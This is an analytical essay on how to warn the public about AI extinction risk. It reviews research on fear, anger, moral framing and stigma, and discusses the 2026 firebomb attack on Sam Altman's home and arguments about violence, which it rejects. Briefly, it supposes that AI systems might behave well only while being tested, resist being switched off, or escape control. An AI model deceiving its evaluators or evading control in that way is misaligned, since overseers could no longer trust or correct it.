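Surveys about AI fit the idea that fear matters but isn't enough. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), how risky people thought AI was and whom they trusted were moderate to strong predictors of support for slowing it down or banning some kinds of it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people in the European Union who feared AI might become uncontrollable were more likely to think there was too little regulation. Support for legal requirements depended mainly on whether people thought existing rules went far enough. Someone can be frightened and still assume that the authorities are managing the risk. These findings are correlations, so they can't show that frightening a person would change their mind about a law.

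### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested that directly for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles she had written or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

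The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of the control group rated existential risk from AI at 7, "extremely high". Among readers of the fearful article, this rose to 9%, still a small minority. The share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fearful article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

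Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the three did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does. People who felt more afraid were more supportive, as were those who thought regulation would work. The hopeful article seems to have done well because people found it more credible and because it made regulation look more effective, which is roughly what Witte's model predicts.

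Fear did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt hopeful tended to support a pause less, perhaps because those who think the problem is nearly solved see no reason to stop. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles slightly raised people's intention to read more about the risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months.

Roniger used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could have affected the results. She assigned the articles at random, but she couldn't do the same with readers' feelings. People who already thought AI was dangerous may have felt more fear while reading and also been readier to support a pause, without the fear causing the support. She recorded people's intentions but not their later actions. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had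 trouble choosing the right statistics. The result for perceived risk is the most trustworthy, because the same order appeared on all her measures of existential risk.

### Do reminders of death make people reject a message?

One objection, specific to messages about extinction, comes from terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to help explain why such messages scored badly. In this theory, people reminded of their own death first push the thought away, for example by finding fault with the information. Later, when death is no longer on their minds, they protect themselves by bolstering their self-esteem and their view of the world.

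Tannenbaum and colleagues could check this, because people in 89 of their 248 samples saw messages that mentioned death. If the theory is right, such messages should work better after a delay than immediately. They should also work better when they recommend something that can help people feel good about themselves, such as exercise, and worse when they ask people to give up something that does, such as tanning. The researchers did not find convincing support for any of these predictions.

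Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures support the theory slightly more than that verdict suggests. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, and those that didn't had 0.34. The difference is statistically significant when the averages are compared directly (*z* ≈ 2.4). Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the two as equal because their confidence intervals overlap, but the overlap is slight. The averages come from different studies on different subjects, so the mention of death may not explain the difference, and messages that mentioned death still had a positive effect on average. The one negative average, −0.11, came from messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, and it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A speaker might still keep it in mind when talking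 to someone who is proud of working in AI.

A classic result supporting the theory comes from a 1994 study, in which Americans who had just thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for someone who praised the United States over someone who criticized it. In a project called Many Labs 4, psychologists at more than a dozen laboratories couldn't reproduce this result, with or without help from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited too few people. The failure weakens the theory, but it doesn't settle whether people reject frightening warnings, because the experiment tested only how they treat critics of their country.

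Messages about extinction may do badly in tests, but a reflex against thinking about death is a poor explanation. Listeners may find extinction unlikely or see nothing they could do about it. In those cases, avoiding the word "death" would accomplish little, and the speaker needs to offer a better reason to believe extinction could happen or a credible way to respond to the risk.

### Doom and the climate

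Climate campaigners have argued about whether to use fear for much longer. Per Espen Stoknes, a psychologist and economist, says that apocalyptic stories about global warming lead to guilt, denial and disengagement, and that people also need stories about what a good outcome would look like. An Oxford study found a disaster framing in more than 80% of climate news stories. If Stoknes is right, much of that coverage has been putting people off. But the amount of gloomy coverage doesn't by itself show that he is right, since many other things have held back climate action.

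A large experiment published in 2024 tested the question more directly, trying eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a deliberately bleak account of what climate change will do. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Participants could also have real trees planted by working through a tedious task. The bleak account reduced their effort on this task, and none of the other interventions increased it.

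Posting takes a second and the task took patience, so fear may help a warning about AI to spread without making the people who spread it do anything harder. In one respect, fear should be more useful for AI than for climate, because most people have heard the climate warning many times, whereas a stranger may be hearing the argument about loss of control for the first time. But most people also know of something that would reduce emissions, such as solar panels, even if they doubt that the world will do enough, while few could name anything that would keep a superintelligent system under control.

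In the study of human-like language, nobody measured whether people who read the "Doomsday" packet were more ready to act afterwards. A warning that also tells people what they can do is therefore probably the better choice, but the evidence for this comes mostly from research about health.

### One warning with and without a response

Without a response, a short message might be:

> Companies are trying to build AI smarter than people, and nobody knows how to be sure of controlling it. If they fail, it could kill all of us.

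With one, it might continue:

> Companies are trying to build AI smarter than people, and nobody knows how to make sure they can control it. If they can't, it could kill all of us. Congress could make them pass independent safety tests before they go any further. That might not be enough, but it would give people a chance to find the problem and stop. Most Americans already want rules like that, and you can ask your representative for them.

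The addition takes about 18 seconds. In it, the speaker names a response, explains how it would help, and gives the listener a part in it. The line about most Americans is based on Quinnipiac's result for independent safety standards. It is included because one call seems less futile to someone who knows that others want the same thing. No study has tested this pair of messages.

A campaigner will be tempted to cut "That might not be enough," but leaving it out would be dishonest. A system might behave well only while someone is testing it, and nobody has shown that any law would prevent a loss of control. "If we pass this bill, we'll be safe" and "Your call could save the world" would be stronger statements of efficacy, but they aren't true. A speaker can honestly say that particular measures would improve the odds, that governments can require them, and that public pressure makes governments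 more likely to do so.

The speaker also has to believe in the response they propose. Someone who thinks that only a halt would work should ask for a halt, because proposing tests instead would mislead the listener. As Soares argued about the California bill, a remedy too small for the danger also makes the danger hard to believe. That speaker should also be careful about describing safety research as going well, because in Roniger's experiment, people who felt hopeful were less inclined to support a pause.

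## What do anger and moral condemnation add?

Someone who hears a frightening warning learns that something terrible could happen, but not whose fault it would be. Some campaigners think the speaker should also say who would be at fault. Particular people are building AGI and could stop, whereas an asteroid strike would be nobody's fault.

Appeals to anger and morality take several forms. An anger appeal presents a harm as unjust and someone's fault. Moral framing presents an issue as a matter of right and wrong. A speaker can do this calmly and without naming anyone, for example by saying "It's wrong to risk other people's lives without asking them." Moral reframing fits an issue to values the audience already holds, perhaps by talking about stewardship to churchgoers and fair treatment to union members. Stigmatization makes it shameful to belong to a group, such as an occupation, regardless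 of what each member has done.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, used all four methods in one speech to American conservatives in September 2025. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text. He accused AI companies of planning to put everyone out of work and onto welfare, and called superintelligence "world-historically evil". He compared it to mass immigration by beings who would never assimilate, and to a false god. He also asked his audience to ostracize anyone trying to build it, as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". A speaker can use one of these methods without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

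### Why anger needs someone to blame

Psychologists who study appraisal explain emotions by how people judge their situation. In *Patterns of Cognitive Appraisal in Emotion*, Smith and Ellsworth (1985) had students recall times when they felt each of fifteen emotions. Anger was associated with believing someone else was responsible for what had happened, and fear with uncertainty about what would happen.

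Suppose a branch falls on your car in a storm. You're upset, but there is nobody to be angry with. If your neighbor knew the branch was rotten and left it there, you can be angry with her. If she had sawn halfway through it for firewood, betting that it would fall on her side of the fence, you would be furious, even though the dent is the same in all three cases.

A speaker can describe the risk from AGI as an accident, in which engineers trying to make something useful lose control of it. Listeners may be afraid, but they have little reason for anger. Or the speaker can describe it as a gamble, in which certain companies know they might lose control, expect to profit if they don't, and leave everyone else to share the loss. Both descriptions give the same account of how AI could escape control, but the second adds an earlier decision, made by people who could decide differently. That gives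 listeners someone to blame and also a remedy, because a government can forbid companies from taking the gamble.

This makes misalignment harder to explain, because an angry listener looks for the person in control, and the worry is that nobody would be. Many will conclude that company bosses plan to use AI against the public, which is a fear about misuse. The speaker can prevent this by blaming the bosses for the decision to build the system and keeping that separate from what happens afterwards, for example by saying, "They decide whether to build it, but perhaps nobody will control it once it's running."

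Anger may also make the danger look smaller. Lerner and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, ran an experiment with 973 Americans soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fear raised people's estimates of the risks ahead and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. The usual explanation is that angry people feel more certain and more in control. The effect might not carry over to AI, since anyone angry about a gamble must already believe there is something to lose. Still, a speaker who mainly wants to convince people that the risk is high has some reason to prefer fear.

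### One fact in four versions

Take the fact that company heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction and their companies have gone on building more powerful systems. A neutral version might be:

> In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies are still building more powerful AI.

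A fearful one:

> The heads of three leading AI companies have signed a warning about human extinction. They're still building more powerful AI, and if they lose control of it, you and everyone you love could die.

An angry one:

> The heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning that AI could wipe us out, then kept building it. They're gambling with your life for money without asking you.

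And one based on a value that most listeners hold:

> You don't take chances with other people's children. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction from AI, and they're still building it. They should have to show that it's safe before they go any further.

Each version makes claims that the bare fact doesn't, and the speaker has to be able to defend them.

| Version | What it adds | What a sceptic will say |
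|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A hint that the two facts don't fit together | A person can call a risk a priority and still think it small enough to accept. |
| Fearful | Losing control could kill everyone, including the listener | There would be time to notice and stop. |
| Angry | The danger is real, the signers could stop, they carry on for money, and the public never agreed | They may think that stopping would leave the field to someone more careless. |
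| Value-based | The danger is real, the rule about children covers it, and companies could show that a system is safe | Everyone who drives past a school takes some chance with other people's children. |

The angry version makes the most claims that a speaker has to defend. Its weakest words are "for money", because the speaker can't see anyone's motives and the accusation of gambling doesn't depend on them. Without those words, it is still angry but much easier to defend.

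All four versions use the companies' own warnings, which failed to persuade conservatives when Engagious tried them. In the angry version, the warning serves as an admission, so listeners can hold it against the executives without trusting them. But anyone who thinks the warnings were advertising won't believe there was a gamble.

### Testing the case for anger

The argument for an angry message has three premises and a conclusion:

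1. AI companies impose a serious risk on people who haven't consented to it.
2. Identifiable people do this knowingly.
3. Anger moves people to act together.
4. So a message about the risk should say who is to blame.

Nobody has held a vote on whether to build superintelligence. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but that hardly amounts to accepting a risk of extinction, and it isn't evidence of what non-users accept. Polls show broad support for independent safety standards, which suggests that the public doesn't accept the present terms. A defender of the companies can answer that elected governments know what the companies are doing and have allowed it, which is how societies usually consent to new technology. The more important word in the first premise is "serious". Drivers and airlines routinely impose small risks on strangers, and nobody calls it an outrage. People who put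 the chance of extinction at one in a million will see AI the same way, so the speaker has to establish the risk before the lack of consent will make anyone angry.

The second premise is true of some people in the industry, including the company heads who signed the 2023 statement. But many developers think the danger is imaginary, so the premise isn't true of them, and they are at worst careless.

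The hardest cases are developers who believe in the danger and think their taking part lowers it. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without such a company is 20%. Its safety work cuts that by 5 percentage points, but competition from it makes rivals hurry, which adds 8, for a total of 23%. Its staff can be sincere, and right about the 5 points, while overlooking the 8. With other numbers, they would be making everyone safer. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people making the estimate have salaries and shares that depend on the answer. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the estimate, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

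So "They don't care whether you die" is false of some of these people, and a listener who knows one of them will probably stop believing the speaker. If the risk is serious, "They're taking a chance with your life, and nobody asked you" is true even of the sincere ones, because someone who takes a smaller gamble than a rival would have is still gambling with other people's lives.

The main evidence for the third premise is *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, in which van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 results from earlier research. A sense of injustice, a belief that the group could succeed and a feeling of belonging to the group each had a medium-sized effect on collective action. Feelings about injustice, such as anger, predicted action better than the unemotional judgment that something was unfair. This evidence for anger is better than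 any comparable evidence for fear, because it concerns things people do together.

Trippenbach and colleagues noticed that people in their focus groups tended to treat losing a job to AI as a private problem. Anger could help with this, because someone who comes to see the loss as a company's decision has a reason to complain to a legislator. But much of the research on collective action concerned groups with a shared identity and a present grievance, such as students or ethnic minorities. The threatened group here is everybody, which most people don't feel is a group they belong to. Injustice was also a better predictor of protest against a specific event or decision than against lasting, structural disadvantage. That favors a message about one company's plan to release one system over one about the AI race.

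Many of these studies measured what people said they would do, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing an angry account of AGI risk with a calm one. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the gain in action outweighs what anger does to listeners' judgment and to people on the other side.

Research on how anger affects judgment is mixed. Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer (1994), in *Negative Affect and Social Judgment*, found that angry students relied more on stereotypes when deciding whether someone was guilty of misconduct. Moons and Mackie (2007), in *Thinking Straight While Seeing Red*, found that angry people could still tell strong arguments from weak ones. Perhaps angry people think carefully about an argument when they are given one, but fall back on stereotypes when they have to judge a person. If so, a speaker who uses anger should immediately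 explain the reason for the worry, since most listeners already have a stereotype of "greedy tech billionaires".

Anger also makes people less willing to compromise. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on moral conviction more generally in *The Problem with Morality* and concluded that it biases people's thinking and widens divisions between groups. Uncompromising supporters may help a campaign for a total halt, but a campaign that hopes to negotiate safety tests with the companies will find it harder to get them to accept a deal.

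### Do moral words make a message spread?

The best-known figure in favor of moral language is a 20% increase in a post's spread for each moral-emotional word. It comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), which used word lists to count words that were both moral and emotional, such as "hate", in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word of this kind was associated with 17% to 24% more retweets, depending on the subject. Because the effect multiplies, a tweet with three such words should get about 1.7 times as many retweets as one with none (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Words that were only moral or only emotional had smaller effects or none.

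Campaigners who quote the 20% figure tend to leave out two other findings. On gun control and climate change, the extra sharing came disproportionately from people on the tweet author's political side. Anger went with more sharing of tweets about climate change but less sharing of tweets about same-sex marriage. Most of the talk about same-sex marriage was celebratory, and each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets. Sadness went with less sharing on all three subjects.

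Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) doubted the whole result in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They could reproduce it from the original data. But when they tried the same method on six other collections of tweets, they found the effect in only two, and in one of those it disappeared once they controlled for the same things as the original researchers. They also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, and in four of the six collections, tweets with more of those letters were shared more. Those letters are not a plausible reason to share a tweet, so a pattern in a huge set of social media data can pass the usual statistical tests and still be meaningless.

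Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, answered with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, which found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and got 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). At that rate, three such words go with about 40% more sharing, roughly half the gain the original figure implies. The association now looks real, though smaller than first reported. It may not be causal, because people may use words like "evil" mostly about events that others would have shared anyway, and a larger sample doesn't rule that out.

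Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel suggest in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* that such words may spread because of people's motives for sharing, the attention the words attract and the design of the platforms. One motive is to show loyalty to one's group, which would explain why the words spread best among people who already agree. Blame may also matter. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language helped posts spread when the writers blamed individuals, but helped less or not at all when the problem was structural.

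These studies all measured sharing, and none was about AGI. A campaigner trying to rally people who are already worried can expect some benefit from moral language. But someone explaining the risk to a stranger needs the stranger to understand it, and the studies provide no evidence on whether moral language helps with that.

### Fitting the issue to the listener's values

Moral reframing is meant for people who don't already agree. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) gave Americans different arguments for the same policy. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading about equal rights. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument was that the armed forces help poor people get ahead. Few people do this unprompted. When they offered a prize for the argument most likely to persuade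 the other side, only 9% of liberals appealed to conservative values and 8% of conservatives to liberal ones.

The Americans in those experiments had long-held opinions about marriage and the military. Most Americans have no settled view on superintelligence, which might make it easier for a speaker to connect it to a value, or listeners might remember only the value.

Miller's speech is the most thorough attempt at reframing for a single audience. He had noticed that people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" when he talked about extinction, so he covered it quickly and spent most of his time on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived. He reports good questions afterwards and interest from conservative media, but he did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

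The speech also shows a risk of reframing. When a critic asked online whether he shared his audience's fear of atheism, Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and now called himself agnostic. He added that people who worry about AI have been too dismissive of religion to reach believers, which may well be true. But a religious listener who had taken the talk of apostasy at face value could reasonably feel used. A speaker can avoid this by appealing to a value they share with the listener. They can nearly always find one, since almost everybody thinks people should keep their promises and not endanger children.

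A second problem is that anyone can read a speech meant for one side. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong commenter, said he had expected to approve of an attempt to find common ground with conservatives, but found a speech that demonized people, including many who work on AI safety. Talk of godless Californian liberals might also persuade liberals that AI is theirs to defend, which would deepen a partisan divide that surveys already show.

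Ordinary caution is a nonpartisan value. *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?* (Kross, 2024) responds to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who feared that mass campaigns would work, if at all, by spreading false beliefs that happened to make AGI sound risky. Kross thinks a campaign can be honest without making everyone an expert. A speaker can say that companies are trying to build something smarter than people and that the best experts disagree about whether it's safe. Stopping might cause an unnecessary delay, but continuing might cause extinction, so it makes sense to stop until somebody knows more.

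That message blames nobody and has no technical details for a critic to pick apart. It also uses the disagreement among experts as part of its argument, so a listener who later hears a sceptical scientist has no reason to feel deceived. Its weak point is the comparison between the two mistakes. If extinction were very unlikely, a long delay in finding cures for diseases could be the worse mistake, so a listener can still ask how likely extinction is. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares suggests another way to be forceful without accusing anyone, which is to ask dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't.

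### What Americans already condemn

Some people object to AI on moral grounds before any campaigner has spoken to them. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint covering four studies, reports that American headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralized AI about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food. In representative samples, between 6% and 44% of people opposed AI outright, depending on what it was for. Most opponents gave answers that suggest they were following a moral rule rather than weighing harms and benefits. In an earlier version of the preprint, for example, most said they would still object if the AI proved beneficial.

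These views also predicted behavior. After 75 days for some participants and 573 days for others, the researchers gave them a task in which using AI would help. Each additional standard deviation of moralization in the earlier survey predicted 42% lower use of AI. Few effects in research on messages about AI last a year and a half, which could lead campaigners to encourage moral objections of this kind.

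But moral opposition that doesn't depend on consequences is an odd basis for warning people about them. Believing that AI art is wrong whatever it leads to doesn't teach people why a system might resist being switched off. They may refuse to use a chatbot and have no view on whether a company should be allowed to build superintelligence. No safety test would satisfy them either, because they don't object on safety grounds. The preprint also found that a single general attitude lay behind people's views of different uses of AI, which suggests that it's difficult to stir up moral feeling against AGI alone.

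People do distinguish between uses of AI when judging what is acceptable. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) had 589 Americans each rate the acceptability of some of 100 uses, from thanking an assistant to letting AI set criminal sentences. Participants also ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. These five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation between uses in average acceptability, though predicting any one person's opinion is much harder. The same people rated acceptability and ticked the qualities in one sitting, which probably made the match closer.

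The result may not apply to building superintelligence, since that is not something a person does with an AI product. If it does, a speaker can talk about dishonesty and accountability as well as risk. The speaker would need evidence to say "They tell investors one thing and the public another." "If it goes wrong, nobody will answer for it" is easier to support, since nobody could hold a company to account after an extinction.

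### Stigmatizing everyone who builds it

Anger at a company's decision could fade if the company changed course, and Miller wants something more lasting. He argued in an online comment, and again under the text of his speech, that laws and treaties will be too slow and that ordinary people's main power is to stigmatize everyone associated with building AGI or superintelligence. He thinks the public can take away developers' prestige even if it can't take away their salaries.

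Miller set out how this would work in a 2023 essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, presented as a prediction and not yet a recommendation. Developing AGI takes talent and money. Once the public saw the work as evil, friends and relatives would shun the people doing it, and many would move to other well-paid computing jobs. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too. Miller thinks AI researchers are especially vulnerable to such a backlash because they are used to being admired. He rules out violence, which he says almost always damages the cause it is meant to serve.

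Stigma has an advantage over most proposals because people can apply it without waiting for a government. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that demonstrates against AI companies and campaigns for a halt. She makes a related case for public confrontation, arguing that people worried about AI relied too long on friendly relations with the companies and neglected the public. People can accept that argument without wanting to shun every engineer.

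Miller's essay contains a good argument against his plan. He describes researchers in long-stigmatized fields, such as the genetics of behavior, as "self-selected for orneriness", because the people who minded disapproval left. The same would presumably happen in AI. The first to leave would be those who most dislike being thought reckless, and they are probably the most likely to delay a release or report a problem. Whether the field would then be safer depends on whether the slowdown from their leaving outweighed the loss of caution, and nobody has measured either. Many developers also live among other developers, whose approval may matter more to them than a stranger's contempt.

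The anger might also be directed at the wrong kind of AI. Miller expects unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence to provoke the backlash. One commenter on the essay predicted that outrage over today's products would never lead to the well-aimed, worldwide measures needed to slow AGI. Miller himself doesn't object to narrow AI such as the matchmaking app made by a company he advises, but it's doubtful that an angry public would distinguish it from AGI.

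People who prefer to cooperate with developers worry most about the word "associated", which covers the engineers who test systems for dangerous behavior as well as the executives who decide to release them. Sotala objected that anyone the speech convinced would dismiss the people who have worked hardest on making AI safe. Miller answered that such work is often "safety-washing", which lets companies look responsible while they continue development. He may be right about some of it, but independent tests and incident reports depend on people who understand these systems, and many of those people work for the companies or used to. In an online debate with Miller, Oliver Habryka favored stigma for people responsible for frontier development but not for everyone associated with it, and Miller largely agreed.

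The narrower version condemns the decision to build superintelligence, so a speaker can still praise an engineer who refuses to take part or reports a danger. Condemning everyone who ever worked at an AI company would make Jacob Coxon, whose warning went viral after he left Anthropic, as guilty as the colleagues who stayed.

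## Does condemning AI developers encourage violence, and does violence discredit the cause?

Five months before Coxon's warning, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man accused of it had written about AI causing human extinction and posted on the forums of two groups that campaign against advanced AI. An OpenAI executive complained about irresponsible criticism, while people online called the attacker a hero.

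The argument that followed mixed up two questions. One is whether people who think AI will probably kill everyone would have to endorse violence to be consistent. The other is whether hearing such warnings makes anyone more likely to commit violence. Peaceful campaigners also need to know how an attack affects their support.

### The case against the accused

The allegations come mainly from FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Police arrested him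 at the headquarters and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document opposing AI that listed the names and addresses of executives and investors.

California prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and with arson and other offenses. They allege that he traveled from Texas with a knife, a gun and a list of targets (SF District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). Federal prosecutors also charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. On May 5 he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry 19 years to life in prison (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

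His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes the attack to a mental health crisis and says he had no desire to harm anyone. At a bail hearing, she said he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor answered that he had planned the attack for weeks and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, to find out whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

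At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

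### What he wrote on the forums

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, said the accused had no role in the group. He had joined its Discord chat forum, which is open to anyone, about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), the group said none of them explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

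He also asked on the forum of Stop AI, a separate protest group, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says he stopped posting when someone told him it would. CNN's Clare Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024.

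Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called it "the opposite of everything we stand for". Stop AI said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence in actions and statements. It also said its co-founders had made provocative statements about violence in the previous year and that the group had removed them. The Future of Life Institute, which is not known to have had any contact with the accused, also condemned violence and intimidation.

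The forum records don't show that either group encouraged him. If Stop AI's account is right, its rule kept violent talk off the forum, but moderators can't use a rule like that to find out what a person does after leaving. Someone who asks whether a forum allows talk of violence may be joking or just careful, and a volunteer has to guess why they asked. A campaign that recruits from the general public will face this problem more often as it grows.

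### Whom people blamed

OpenAI said in a statement that there was no place in a democracy for violence against anyone, whichever side of the debate they were on. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, went further, telling the *San Francisco Standard* that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas out has consequences.

Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. He called the violence terrible and unjustified, and thought a few bad actors might have encouraged it. But he objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting that they shouldn't voice their concerns. Duffy reports that Wolfe said his impression changed after he read Lehane's full remarks, because Lehane had also said there were legitimate reasons to have questions and that OpenAI should be honest about AI's benefits.

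From the start, press coverage linked the accused to his beliefs. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) introduced him as an "AI doomer". *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, traces the attack to the same writing about extinction that inspired the founding of OpenAI. It imagines how a radicalized young man who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone might see arson as the lesser evil. But its main complaint is that people worried about extinction raised an alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action. For years they had preferred technical essays and closed-door meetings, so when the public did get angry, populists and radicalized individuals took the place of that coalition.

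That is not a very convincing explanation of this attack. The accused had found two groups that organize peaceful protest, and his lawyer says he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures. If the allegations are true, he had an outlet and it wasn't enough. The argument applies much better to the people who cheered the attack. Many of the Instagram and Reddit users who joked about bail funds had no visible connection with AI safety and seemed angry at billionaires in general. A union or a local campaign might give them a peaceful outlet for that anger.

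Violence over AI can also have motives other than fear of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis city councilman, just after a data center was approved in his district, and left a note opposing data centers. Talking about local grievances instead of extinction therefore doesn't remove the risk of violence.

### From extinction to violence, premise by premise

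The charge that belief in extinction commits a person to violence needs more than the belief:

1. If companies go on building more capable AI, it will probably kill everyone.
2. Violence against the people building it would make that less likely.
3. No peaceful course of action would do as well.
4. When enough lives are at stake, it is permissible to kill or injure people to save them.
5. So anyone who accepts the first premise should support violence.

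Some critics use this argument to conclude that the believers are dangerous. Others conclude that they don't really mean it, since they hold meetings and write to legislators instead of using violence. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that many other people are dangerous or insincere. Many people believe that abortion kills hundreds of thousands of children a year, or that burning coal will kill millions, and hardly any of them attack clinics or power stations. Most would say that their belief never required violence, and they would be right, because believing that something kills many people doesn't establish that violence would help or is allowed.

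The second premise is false on any realistic account of the industry. Several companies in more than one country are building these systems, and the knowledge is spread among thousands of employees and a large published literature. A company can replace an executive within days. After an attack, it would also hire more guards, publish less and ask the government for protection, all of which make it harder for outsiders to see what it is doing. Transformer's essay mentions the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and certainly saves several others, but killing someone at an AI company offers no such certainty.

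Violence would also damage the measures most likely to work. A treaty on advanced AI would need rival governments to trust each other's inspectors, and a domestic law would need legislators who aren't afraid of appearing to reward an arsonist. Independent tests depend on engineers being willing to talk to outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 50% without a treaty and 10% with one, and that a treaty has a 20% chance of being adopted. The overall risk is 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If an attack halves the treaty's chances, the risk rises to 46%. Those four percentage points should matter most to someone who thinks the stakes are enormous, so that belief is a reason to oppose violence.

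A defender of the argument could choose other numbers, assuming that an attack would frighten governments into acting. The reply then depends on evidence about how people react to violence. It would be uncomfortable if that reply were the only objection to violence.

Moral limits also count against violence. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even if nobody would find out. Some philosophers who agree would make an exception if enough lives were at stake, and preventing extinction is the obvious candidate. But their examples assume that the killing will work and that nothing else will, which a person planning an attack can't know. The same uncertainty undermines a claim of self-defense, which normally requires an immediate threat and no other way to stop it.

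Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about extinction are as blunt as anyone's, argued in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, that people are very good at convincing themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, and should therefore follow rules against such acts even when an exception looks right to them. A person who has reasoned from a forecast about technology to killing a stranger has probably made a mistake, and if they act on it, they can't undo the harm.

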